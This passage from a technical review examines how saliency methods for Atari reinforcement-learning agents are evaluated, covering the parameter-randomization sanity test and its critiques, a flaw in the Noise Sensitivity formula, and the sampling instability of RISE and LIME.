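The third measure compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), where the gradients are changes in saliency from pixel to pixel. The procedure divides each map into cells of 3 × 3 pixels and records how much of the change in each cell runs in each direction. It then computes the Pearson correlation between the histograms of the two maps. The result depends mainly on the position and direction of the edges in each map.

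#### Reversed signs

Randomizing the weights can turn a map into its negative, so that the most salient pixels become the least salient. The Spearman correlation is then −1, which looks like the greatest possible change even though the map contains the same shapes. Following Leon Sixt and colleagues, Huber and colleagues therefore computed the similarity for both the new map and the new map multiplied by −1, and kept the higher value.

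The correction applies only when the entire map is reversed. If random weights reverse the scores of only some pixels, the similarity still falls.

#### Calibration on random maps

A similarity of 0.3 means little unless one knows how similar unrelated maps are. Huber and colleagues therefore compared 100 pairs of random maps and got these averages:

| Distribution of pixel values | Spearman | SSIM | HOG |
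|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0087 | 0.0136 | 0.0096 |
| Gaussian | 0.0093 | 0.0374 | 0.0087 |

All of them are close to zero, as they should be. The small positive Spearman values probably come from the sign correction. For two random maps of 7,056 pixels, the correlation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.012. Keeping the higher of $\rho$ and $-\rho$ raises the average to 0.0095, close to both reported values.

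Real saliency maps are much smoother than these random ones, which makes chance similarities larger. If each map consisted of 49 blocks of 12 × 12 pixels, each filled with a single random value, the average correlation after the sign correction would be about 0.12. A similarity of 0.1 between two smooth maps is therefore not evidence that a method ignores the weights, even though it's more than ten times the calibration value.

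### Results for the five methods

Occlusion Sensitivity, SARFA and RISE clearly depend on the learned weights. Huber and colleagues describe this dependence as generally comparable to that of the best gradient-based methods in the original study by Adebayo and colleagues and the best relevance-propagation methods tested by Sixt and colleagues. The comparison is only approximate because the studies used different networks, images and settings for the measures. For example, Adebayo and colleagues used HOG cells of 16 × 16 pixels on much larger images.

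The benchmark graphs the average similarity after each step, for all games together and for each game. The discussion treats Noise Sensitivity and LIME as the only exceptions and names no game in which another method failed.

In the combined graph, the 99% confidence intervals are so narrow that they are barely visible. However, Huber and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between draws of random weights.

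As far as they knew, these were the first such tests of different perturbation-based methods on any kind of network, though the original study had included one perturbation method, by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, in its appendix. They mention one earlier test in reinforcement learning, from a 2021 study of how people understand agents, in which Huber, Weitz, André and Amir tested a single method that passes relevance scores backward through the network.

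#### Why LIME looks unchanged on one measure

LIME did well on Spearman and SSIM, but its HOG correlation remained very high. Huber and colleagues doubt that this shows a weak dependence on the weights. LIME divides the image into superpixels before it runs the network, so the superpixels are the same for the trained agent and for every random version. Each superpixel has a uniform score, so its border forms a hard edge in the map, and random weights change the scores on either side without moving the edge.

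For instance, two neighboring superpixels might score 0.9 and 0.1 in the original map and 0.2 and 0.6 in the random one. Their order has reversed, which lowers the Spearman correlation, but the edge between them keeps its position and direction. HOG usually ignores which side of an edge is brighter and adjusts for local contrast, so its output may hardly change.

This explanation is convincing, but the calibration could not confirm it because the random maps had no superpixels. A better control would give random scores to the superpixels of a real frame and compare pairs of such maps. If their HOG correlation were as high as LIME's, the superpixel edges would explain the whole effect, and LIME would pass the test without reservation.

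Padmanabhan and colleagues found a similar artifact with SSIM. After randomization, guided backpropagation maps of Faster R-CNN showed a checkerboard pattern. The pattern shifted across the image, but SSIM stayed high because the texture remained similar. In both cases, a regular structure that did not come from the learned weights raised the score on one similarity measure.

### The problem with Noise Sensitivity

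Noise Sensitivity depended little on the weights of the output layer compared with Occlusion Sensitivity, which is a serious flaw for explaining an action. The output layer computes all the Q-values, so randomizing its weights makes the agent's preferences among the actions arbitrary. A map that looks much the same after randomization can't contain much information about those preferences.

The two methods are similar in principle. They differ in the perturbation and in the formula, and Huber and colleagues changed one of these at a time:

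| Version | Perturbation | Output that counts | Dependence on the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurred circle | All actions, squared | Low |
| Noise Sensitivity Black | Black circle | All actions, squared | About the same |
| Noise Sensitivity Chosen Action | Blurred circle | Chosen action | Much higher |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Black square | Chosen action | High |

The formula is therefore responsible. Huber and colleagues suggest that the original formula measures a general increase in entropy among the outputs, while the replacement measures a more specific change. They describe their result as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' objection that the method takes all actions into account.

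Black circles had already been used in *Implementation and Comparison of Occlusion-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Limmer, 2020), a bachelor's thesis that preceded the benchmark. Limmer applied Noise Sensitivity to a Pac-Man agent and got poor maps, which highlighted seemingly random areas of the maze and never focused on Pac-Man or the ghosts. Blurred circles are mostly gray, like the walls in the network's input, so Limmer suspected that the network treated them as walls. With black circles, the maps marked Pac-Man and nearby ghosts, which looked like a major improvement.

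Black circles barely changed the method's weak dependence on the output layer in the randomization test, even though they made its maps look fixed. Counting only the chosen action did improve the test result, but this change has no reported insertion scores, so it remains unclear whether the resulting maps also identify the right pixels.

### Why random output weights change these maps so little

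Huber and colleagues do not derive their result mathematically. A short calculation, which adds to their explanation and is not part of the benchmark, suggests a more specific reason than entropy.

Let $h$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let $\Delta h$ be the difference between their values for the original frame and for the perturbed one. The output layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row of weights per action and adds a constant to each result. The constants cancel when we compare two frames, so the scores are

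$$S_{\text{noise}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{\text{action}} = w\cdot\Delta h$$

where $w$ is the row for the action being explained. The second formula is that of Occlusion Sensitivity after normalization. The first step of the test changes $W$ but leaves $\Delta h$ as it was, because all the earlier layers keep their trained weights.

The first formula can be insensitive even to an extreme change in the network's parameters. Multiplying every weight and constant in the output layer by −1 makes the agent prefer, in every state, the action it previously ranked lowest. But squaring removes the sign, so every Noise Sensitivity map stays exactly the same.

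Random weights have a similar effect on average. Suppose that the entries of $W$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and that there are $m$ actions. Each change in a Q-value then has a mean of 0 and a variance of $\sigma^2\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$. Adding up the $m$ squares gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{noise}}] = \frac{m\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

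The expected map is therefore a map of $\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$, the size of the change in the hidden layer, and does not depend on anything the output layer learned. Maps from individual draws of $W$ vary around this average with a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/m}$, so they follow $\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$ more closely in games with more actions.

If the map instead uses the score of a single action, the product $w\cdot\Delta h$ is as likely to be negative as positive for a random $w$. A patch that changes the hidden layer a lot may therefore rank near the top or the bottom in saliency.

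#### An example with two hidden units

In a made-up example, a network has two hidden units and two actions. Its trained output weights are (2, 1) for the action being explained and (1, 1) for the other. Randomization replaces them with (−1, 1) and (1, 2).

| Patch hides | $\Delta h$ | Single action, trained | Single action, random | Noise Sensitivity, trained | Noise Sensitivity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
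| Ball | (4, 2) | 10 | −2 | 68 | 34 |
| Paddle | (1, 3) | 5 | 2 | 20.5 | 26.5 |
| Wall | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Background | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the single-action formula, the ball drops from first place to last. The rank differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - 6\cdot 12/60 = -0.2$, or 0.2 after the sign correction. Under Noise Sensitivity, the order stays the same, so the correlation is 1. A different draw of random weights could produce a smaller contrast, but the example shows that the same change in the network can reorder one method's ranking and leave the other's unchanged.

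#### How the number of actions matters

For larger networks, we can calculate how often a random output layer preserves the order of two patches. Suppose one patch changes the hidden layer twice as much as the other, and the two changes are at right angles. The table gives the chance that the first patch still ranks higher, using the numbers of actions in the standard Atari environments.

| Score | Actions | Relative spread | Larger change ranks higher |
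|---|---|---|---|
| Noise Sensitivity, Frostbite | 18 | 0.33 | 99.7% |
| Noise Sensitivity, Pac-Man | 9 | 0.47 | 97% |
| Noise Sensitivity, Space Invaders | 6 | 0.58 | 94% |
| Noise Sensitivity, Breakout | 4 | 0.71 | 90% |
| Squared change of one action | 1 | 1.41 | 70% |
| Change of one action, with sign | 1 | – | 50% |

The last row is what a coin toss would give. It may also explain why most of the other methods pass. RISE and LIME use only the chosen action's Q-value and do not square its changes. SARFA uses the Q-values of all actions, but it gives a patch a high score only if hiding the patch lowers the chosen action's share. With random output weights, hiding many of the patches that matter most to the hidden layer will raise that share instead, so those patches will lose their high rank.

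If the calculation is right, randomizing the output layer should change Noise Sensitivity's maps least in Frostbite and most in Breakout. Comparing the benchmark's graphs for each game tests this only weakly, because the four agents also differ in how their hidden layers respond to a perturbation. A cleaner experiment would use only the Frostbite agent and compute the score from 4, 9 or all 18 of its outputs.

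The percentages also overstate the similarity that the test would find. They measure how closely a random map follows $\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$, but the test compares the random map with the original map, which depends on the trained weights. In a DQN, a perturbation often shifts all the Q-values together, so the rows of the trained $W$ may be much alike. The original map then follows the squared change of roughly one quantity and can differ considerably from $\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$. The two maps will still agree if some patches, such as those over empty background, change the hidden layer far less than others. The argument also covers only the first step, since randomizing FC1 changes $\Delta h$ itself.

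The single-action formula would also fail the test if every patch changed the hidden layer in the same direction. Then $w\cdot\Delta h$ would equal the size of the change times the same random number for every patch. New weights could only rescale the map or reverse its sign, and the sign correction would undo the reversal. Occlusion Sensitivity's maps change strongly when the output layer is randomized, which suggests that patches don't all change the hidden layer in the same direction in the benchmark's agents.

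The repaired version of Noise Sensitivity both dropped the other actions and stopped squaring the change. Judging by the table, both changes matter. Squaring the chosen action's change would keep the order of the two patches in 70% of draws, compared with 90% or more for the original formula and 50% for the signed change. Running the test on this intermediate version would show how much of the problem comes from including the other actions, which Puri and colleagues objected to, and how much comes from discarding the sign.

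## What can the parameter-randomization test get wrong?

The parameter-randomization test can pass a map that is mostly noise and fail one that stayed similar for good reasons. Its critics agree with Adebayo and colleagues that a saliency map should depend on the network's weights, but they object to judging how good a method is by how much its maps change.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared saliency methods on three image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs, and found that two tests gave conflicting results. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than three gradient-based methods. LRP passes relevance scores backward from the output to the pixels. But when they replaced the 30 most salient regions of each photograph with blurred copies, guided backpropagation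 and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient-based methods. This second test is a form of deletion and shares its weaknesses, so the conflict alone doesn't show which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues then identified two problems with the randomization test.

### Noisy maps score well

The test rewards low similarity, and noise is a cheap way to get it. If two maps have zero covariance, the second factor of SSIM shrinks to

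$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

which is close to zero unless the maps are nearly flat. Binder and colleagues prove that no map with a non-negative covariance can do better. They prove the same for the Spearman correlation and for the mean squared error.

A method that ignored the agent and drew a new random map each time would score about 0.009 at every step, matching the Atari benchmark's calibration value. So it would appear to depend on the weights as strongly as any method could.

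A little noise also helps. Suppose a map is the sum of a fixed pattern with variance $\sigma_s^2$, which ignores the weights, and fresh noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The correlation between two such maps is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

If the noise has four times the variance of the pattern, the correlation is only 0.2, even though nothing in the map depends on the weights.

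Gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, which Binder and colleagues think is why gradient-based methods do so well in the test. On their normalized scale, two unrelated maps with means near zero have a mean squared error of 2, and the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 after randomization. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a method that really depends on the weights would also come close to 2.

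Among the Atari methods, RISE and LIME need checking because they use random perturbations. If the benchmark drew new perturbations for every map, part of the change it measured came from those draws and not from randomizing the parameters. Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity and SARFA involve no random draws. Binder and colleagues also warn, in the version of their paper published in 2023, that tuning a method's settings on the randomization test may select noisier maps. Huber and colleagues avoided this by tuning on insertion curves.

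### Some similarity should remain

The second problem is that randomizing from the output layer down leaves the lower layers intact. Binder and colleagues write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the layers that still have their trained weights and $g$ the random ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither can $f$, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.

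They showed this on VGG-16, a classifier of photographs. They kept the layers up to layer 12, randomized the rest five times and computed LRP maps for images of a fish, a golf ball and a church. Much of the maps' structure survived. For example, the outlines of the fish and the golf ball still stood out, and the maps still marked the grass and the surface of a lake as irrelevant. A map of the activations at layer 12 already showed a similar pattern.

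Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit receives a set $L$ of large activations and a set $S$ of small ones, and every large activation is at least $K$ times as big as every small one. With random normal weights, and given that the large activations contribute a positive sum, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

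For $K=5$ and sets of equal size, this is 6%. If there are nine small activations for every large one, it is 17%. The result covers only a single unit, so it makes the surviving structure in VGG-16 plausible but doesn't prove that a whole network must behave this way.

A third source of similarity, skip connections, doesn't affect the Atari agents because the DQN has none. These connections carry signals past a layer in some classifiers. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of one such classifier, ResNet-34, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

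Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but should not rank the methods that pass.

### Is Noise Sensitivity's result a fault?

Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer. At this step $\phi$ includes the last hidden layer, so Binder and colleagues' argument applies, and we can calculate how much similarity to expect.

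Suppose that hiding a patch barely changes the hidden layer for a share $b$ of the pixels, such as those in empty corridors, and changes it a lot for the rest. Noise Sensitivity squares the changes in the Q-values, so the first group will rank below the second with almost any output weights. Assume that the order within each group is completely unrelated before and after randomization. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ranks of the two groups differ by ½, which gives a covariance of $b(1-b)/4$. The variance of the ranks is 1/12, so

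$$\rho = 3b(1-b)$$

The Spearman correlation is 0.75 if half of the pixels are in the first group and 0.48 if 80% are. For a map of the signed change in a single action's Q-value, the expected correlation is zero, because with random weights the second group's pixels fall at both ends of the ranking.

Given Noise Sensitivity's formula, we should therefore expect some similarity between its maps to remain after randomization. The randomized network's Q-values, as a group, still respond to the same parts of the screen, and the map shows this correctly. But the intact hidden layer doesn't force every method to produce similar maps. When Huber and colleagues kept the blurred circles but measured the effect on only the chosen action, the maps changed far more.

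The result is acceptable if the map is only meant to show which parts of the screen affect the Q-values at all. It is a fault if the map is meant to explain why the agent moved left, because the map would look much the same for a network that ranked the actions arbitrarily.

Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing from the input upward might avoid their objection, since it disrupts the strong activations first. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested this on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Randomizing one layer was enough to reduce the classifier to guessing, whether randomization started at the input or the output. But the maps changed faster when it started at the input, and guided backpropagation no longer seemed nearly independent of the weights. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

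Starting at the output layer revealed that the Noise Sensitivity formula does not depend on which action the agent prefers. The new order would hide this problem, because randomizing the first convolutional layer changes how the hidden layer responds to every patch, so the maps would probably change a lot anyway.

### The verdict depends on the task

A trained and an untrained network may also produce similar maps because the task offers few things to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of handwritten digits. The digit is the only thing in the image, so a correct map of the trained network marks it. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, and the resulting similarity between the maps is not evidence for or against the saliency method.

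Yona and Greenfeld describe the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter tests. They therefore compare maps across several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \bigl(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is an untrained network, and the probability is how likely the image is to come from that task. They built three tasks in which a trained network should look at something different from an untrained one:

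- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit.
- They placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

Guided backpropagation passed in all three tasks. In the second, its maps marked the shape for one network and the digit for the other. In the third, they marked only the espresso, while maps of an untrained network marked both photographs.

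These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but not that it does so on ordinary tasks, where it still fails the original test. A doctor who uses the method on X-rays gains nothing from knowing that it would pass on pairs of photographs. The new criterion is also easy to meet, since a difference on one task can make the whole sum nonzero. Yona and Greenfeld warn that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods. Their evidence is also limited to example maps judged by eye.

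The same confounding can occur in Atari games. A frame of Breakout contains a ball, a paddle and some bricks on a mostly black screen, so both a trained and a random network will respond mainly to these objects. A researcher could add a decoy ball that passes through everything and never affects the score, then train a new agent on this version. The trained agent should learn to ignore the decoy, while a random network would respond to both balls. If a method still marked both balls equally for the trained agent, the task could no longer explain the result, provided that the agent had learned to ignore the decoy.

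### The choice of comparison matters

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of Integrated Gradients on Inception, a photograph classifier. The standard version multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline image, and the other omits this multiplication. After randomization, SSIM was about twice as high for the standard version, whose maps still showed the outlines of the image. But the Spearman correlation fell to nearly zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized. Whether the multiplication appears to make a large difference therefore depends on which similarity measure a researcher uses.

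The result also differed between images and text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews, and both versions gave very different explanations after randomization. BERT receives each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores over this list. Positive and negative scores probably cancel in the sum, which removes most of the pattern that the multiplication adds. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes a related problem in the original study, where some measures showed a clear change between maps that looked very similar.

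In perturbation-based maps, the patch can have an effect similar to this multiplication. A black patch doesn't change a black background, so the background pixels have the same value in every map in the test, no matter how much of the network is randomized.

How the weights are randomized may also matter. Kokhlikyan and colleagues drew new weights with Xavier initialization, a standard way to set a network's starting weights. They also measured infidelity, the squared error when a map is used to predict how small perturbations change the output. For the standard version on Inception, infidelity rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million partway through the randomization. They suspect that random weights make the network's output less smooth, so the saliency method explains the random network badly. A map might then change because the method broke down, which is not the dependence the test is meant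 to detect. However, infidelity also grows with the size of the outputs, which random weights may have increased. Kokhlikyan and colleagues did not compare different initializations, and Adebayo and colleagues had found the same results with two distributions of random weights.

### Two repaired versions of the test

Hedström et al. (2023) proposed two modifications to the parameter-randomization test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* examines them in more detail.

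The smooth version of the test reduces the advantage of noisy maps. It makes 50 copies of the image with random noise added, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. As expected, gradient-based methods scored worse in this version, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removed most of the noise, noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

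Adding noise to Atari frames would create inputs the agent never encountered. For RISE and LIME, it would make more sense to average maps computed with different random perturbations. However, computing 50 maps for each of the 6,000 comparisons and originals, at three seconds per map, would take over ten days on one graphics card for one method and one game.

The efficient version needs only two maps per image, one for the trained network and one for a completely random network. It does not compare them pixel by pixel. Instead, it sorts the saliency values of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The score is the relative increase,

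$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map of the random network. The idea is that a random network has a less informative output, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered.

This solves the problem of choosing a similarity measure, but it detects only changes in the spread of saliency values and ignores changes in their location. Suppose a map gives 10% of the pixels a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. Its entropy is 0.33. If randomization moves the marked region from the ball to the score display, the entropy stays the same and the saliency method scores zero, just like a method that ignores the weights. If the random network's map instead marks half of the pixels, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the saliency method scores 1.13.

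The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, the reverse of the original finding. In a few settings it also ranked a random map above some real methods, although by small margins. *A Fresh Look* compared the tests by measuring whether their scores and rankings stay stable under small disturbances of the image or the weights and change under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Over 16 combinations of classifier, dataset and set of methods, the efficient version had the highest average nine times, the smooth version seven times and the original test never. But all averages were between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences were smaller than their standard deviations.

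The maps from every method in these experiments, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so *A Fresh Look* counts all the methods as passing the pass-or-fail version of the test. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a paper on interpreting a network's neurons, similarly separates pass-or-fail checks from checks with no pass mark. Two comparisons with chance determine whether the results should be interpreted at all, and seven further checks describe the limits of the interpretation.

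### What would a fair chance level need?

To set a pass mark for the test, we need to know how similar two unrelated saliency maps are. The Atari benchmark estimates this similarity from random pixels. Its estimate is too low because real maps are smooth, so their 7,056 pixels contain far fewer independent values. The size of the error depends on the saliency method.

For two unrelated maps with $n$ independent values each, the Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, and the benchmark's sign correction raises its average from zero to about

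$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(n-1)}}$$

The table applies this to the number of separate scores that each method can produce with the benchmark's settings.

| Type of map | Separate scores | Average chance correlation | Exceeded by 5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels, as in the calibration | 7,056 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, 2 × 2 patches | 1,764 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Noise Sensitivity, radius 3 | 784 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
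| LIME with SLIC | about 200 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RISE, 8 × 8 grid | about 64 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

For RISE, the chance level is about ten times the calibrated value. Averaging over 1,000 states doesn't lower it, because the sign correction makes every similarity positive or zero. The average would be 0.10, with a very narrow confidence interval, and a reader might take this as a small but definite failure of the saliency maps to depend on the weights. The true chance levels are probably higher, since neighboring patches often cover the same object or background.

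The calibration has a similar problem with SSIM. In a window where both maps are constant, the variances and the covariance are zero, so the second factor of SSIM equals 1 and the score depends only on the average saliency. Two unrelated maps can therefore have a high SSIM if both have large empty areas, which maps of random pixels lack.

A fair chance level would have to be estimated from real maps, separately for each method, game and similarity measure, with the same sign correction. One way is to shift a map of the trained agent by a random distance, wrapping it around the edges of the frame, and compare it with the map of the randomized agent. The shift preserves the map's smoothness and empty areas but breaks its alignment with the other map. Smoothness and empty areas alone therefore can't explain a similarity well above this level.

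To find out why a trained agent's saliency map resembles a random agent's, a researcher could compare maps of the same state from two agents with different random weights. These agents have learned nothing, so whatever their maps share must come from the frame, the architecture or the saliency method. This comparison can't set the pass mark by itself. An edge detector would produce identical maps for all three agents, so the trained agent's map would be as similar to the random agents' maps as those are to each other, even though the detector ignores the weights.

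## Do the maps stay the same when they are computed again or the agent is trained again?

For a fixed agent and state, Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity and SARFA return the same map every time because they use no random numbers. RISE and LIME do use them, and their maps for photographs can differ considerably between runs, even with more than 10,000 perturbed images per run. Retraining the agent may change the maps from any of these methods, because the new network may have learned to depend on other things. On Atari games, saliency is spread over the game's objects in similar ways for agents trained separately with the same algorithm, at least compared with agents trained with other algorithms.

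Suppose a researcher wants to know how much of the saliency in Pac-Man falls on the ghosts. They train $K$ agents, take $n$ independent states from each and compute $R$ maps per state. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{agent}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{state}}^2}{Kn}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{KnR}$$

where the three $\sigma^2$ are the variances between agents, between states and between repeated runs. In the Atari benchmark, $K=1$, $n=1{,}000$ and $R=1$. Huber and colleagues give standard deviations and confidence intervals over states, but they report no repeated maps of the same state and no retrained agents. More states would not help with the first term, which stays at its full size however many frames one agent supplies.

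The choice of states matters most when there are few of them. Huber and colleagues tuned their methods on ten states picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm with an adjustable requirement for how different the states must be from each other. When the states only had to differ a little, they reproduced the full ranking of settings less well than random states did.

### The sampling error of RISE

RISE is a Monte Carlo method, as *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out: it estimates an average from a random sample. To see how large the error is, imagine a network that gives every frame the same Q-value $c$. No pixel matters to it, so the map should be flat. But the RISE score of a pixel is $c$ times the number of masks that keep the pixel, divided by $pN$. With binary masks, this number follows a binomial distribution with mean $pN$ and variance $Np(1-p)$.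 The score therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{c\sqrt{Np(1-p)}}{pN}=c\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

The benchmark used $p=0.5$ and $N=1{,}000$, which gives a noise level of 0.03 for $c=1$ and 1.58 for $c=50$, the two Q-values mentioned earlier for Pac-Man. The noise depends on the average Q-value of the masked frames, which Huber and colleagues do not report. If that average is high wherever the original Q-value is high, the maps of the most valuable states contain the most noise.

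Subtracting the mean output $\bar q$ of the masked frames removes this part of the noise:

$$S'(\lambda)=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_i(\lambda)\,\bigl(q(M_i\odot I)-\bar q\bigr)$$

Adding $c$ to every output also adds $c$ to $\bar q$, so the differences stay the same. The remaining noise for a pixel that doesn't matter is about $s\sqrt{(1-p)/(pN)}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outputs across masked frames. The correction needs no additional runs of the network.

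A hypothetical agent shows how much the choice of masks can matter. The frame has 64 cells, and each visible cell adds its own fixed amount to the Q-value. These amounts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $p=0.5$, the true RISE scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across cells, and the outputs have a standard deviation of 4 across masks. The table gives the expected correlation between two maps of the same state computed with different masks.

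| Masks | Mean output 1 | Mean output 50 | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 32,768 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

With 1,000 masks and a mean output of 50, the two maps barely resemble each other, even though the agent depends on the cells in the same way as in the first column.

Real RISE masks aren't binary, because enlarging them creates values between 0 and 1, as *Explaining by Removing* notes. These intermediate values lower the noise from the offset by about a third on average. Enlarging the masks also makes neighboring pixels have similar errors, so the noise appears as smooth blobs roughly the size of a mask cell, about ten pixels across in the benchmark. A viewer could easily mistake one for a region that matters to the agent.

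The benchmark's search for settings hints that sampling noise hurt RISE. Its four best settings used 2,500 or 3,000 masks and values of $p$ from 0.7 to 0.9. By the formula, they have only 21% to 38% of the noise of the setting in the final comparison. Two of them also applied a softmax to the Q-values, which keeps the outputs below 1, preventing large offsets. But a higher $p$ also keeps the frames closer to real ones, which may help for other reasons. Huber and colleagues also once describe $p$ as the probability of hiding a pixel, and on that reading the higher values would increase the noise. Repeating the comparison with the mean subtracted would show whether sampling noise hurt RISE.

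### Measured instability of RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues tested their saliency method, RISE, with 4,000 random masks for one image classifier and 8,000 for another. They averaged their results over three runs and took the low standard deviations as a sign that the choice of masks hardly matters. However, a score averaged over many photographs can be stable even if individual maps change from run to run, and they acknowledge that RISE sometimes produces noisy maps.

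Lukas Brunke, Prateek Agrawal and Nikhil George examined individual maps in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*. They ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 32,768 new masks per run, and measured the distance between each photograph's three maps. With $p=0.5$, the maps converged for only 389 photographs. That number depends on a threshold that they set at the peak of the distribution of distances and checked by eye.

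For a photograph of goldfish, the maps converged with $p=0.1$ but not with $p=0.5$, even though a lower $p$ means more noise in the formula if the mean output stays the same. A classifier given only a tenth of a photograph will usually assign the class a low probability, and this lower mean output reduces the noise. Lowering $p$ would not necessarily reduce the noise for an Atari agent, whose Q-values can stay high when most of the frame is black.

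### Why LIME varies between runs

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly perturbed frames. If the model includes a constant term, a constant offset in the Q-values does no harm, because that term absorbs it. The error comes from the part of the output that the linear model can't explain. If this part has a standard deviation of $s$, and LIME hides each of $d$ superpixels half of the time and weights all samples equally, the standard error of one superpixel's weight is about

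$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{N-d-1}}$$

With the benchmark's SLIC setting (2,000 samples and about 200 superpixels), this is about $0.05s$. The error grows quickly when the number of superpixels approaches the number of samples.

LIME normally gives more weight to samples that resemble the original image, and this can leave it with very few useful samples. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, computed maps of a photograph with two random seeds and 16,384 samples each. The Jaccard index of the two explanations, the number of superpixels that both select divided by the number that at least one selects, was below 0.4. Tan and colleagues trace this to the weight

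$$\pi(z')=\exp\left(-\frac{k}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden superpixels and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. Hiding one superpixel reduces the weight to about $10^{-7}$, and hiding ten out of 20 reduces it to about $10^{-70}$. Only about two in 100,000 random samples hide at most one of 20 superpixels. The regression therefore depends on a few samples with tiny weights, and the penalty that LIME places on large coefficients pulls the map toward zero.

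The Atari benchmark probably did not have this problem in such an extreme form. With 200 superpixels, even the least perturbed of 2,000 samples would hide about 77 of them, and its weight would round to zero. LIME could not have scored well on the insertion curves with such weights. Huber and colleagues list no kernel width among their settings, and implementations can measure distance differently. For example, if the distance is one minus the cosine similarity between the visible superpixels of the sample and those of the original image, a sample that hides half of the superpixels has a weight of about 0.25.

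LIME is also unstable on other kinds of data. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same prediction by a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each explanation was limited to five features, and the 100 explanations had only three in common. For text classifiers, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that changing LIME's number of samples from the default of 5,000 lowered the similarity of the explanations by 16% to 28.5% on average.

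### Proposed repairs

The simplest way to make a map reproducible is to fix the random seed, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests. This does not make the map more accurate, since another seed might still have given a different one. Using more samples reduces the error, but *S-LIME* notes that it is hard to know how many are enough without repeating the run. *Green LIME* (2025) lists methods that choose the sample size adaptively, optimize the kernel width or replace the random samples with clusters of training data. According to *OptiLIME* (2020), using clusters instead of random samples gives stable explanations but can approximate the model badly where there are few training examples.

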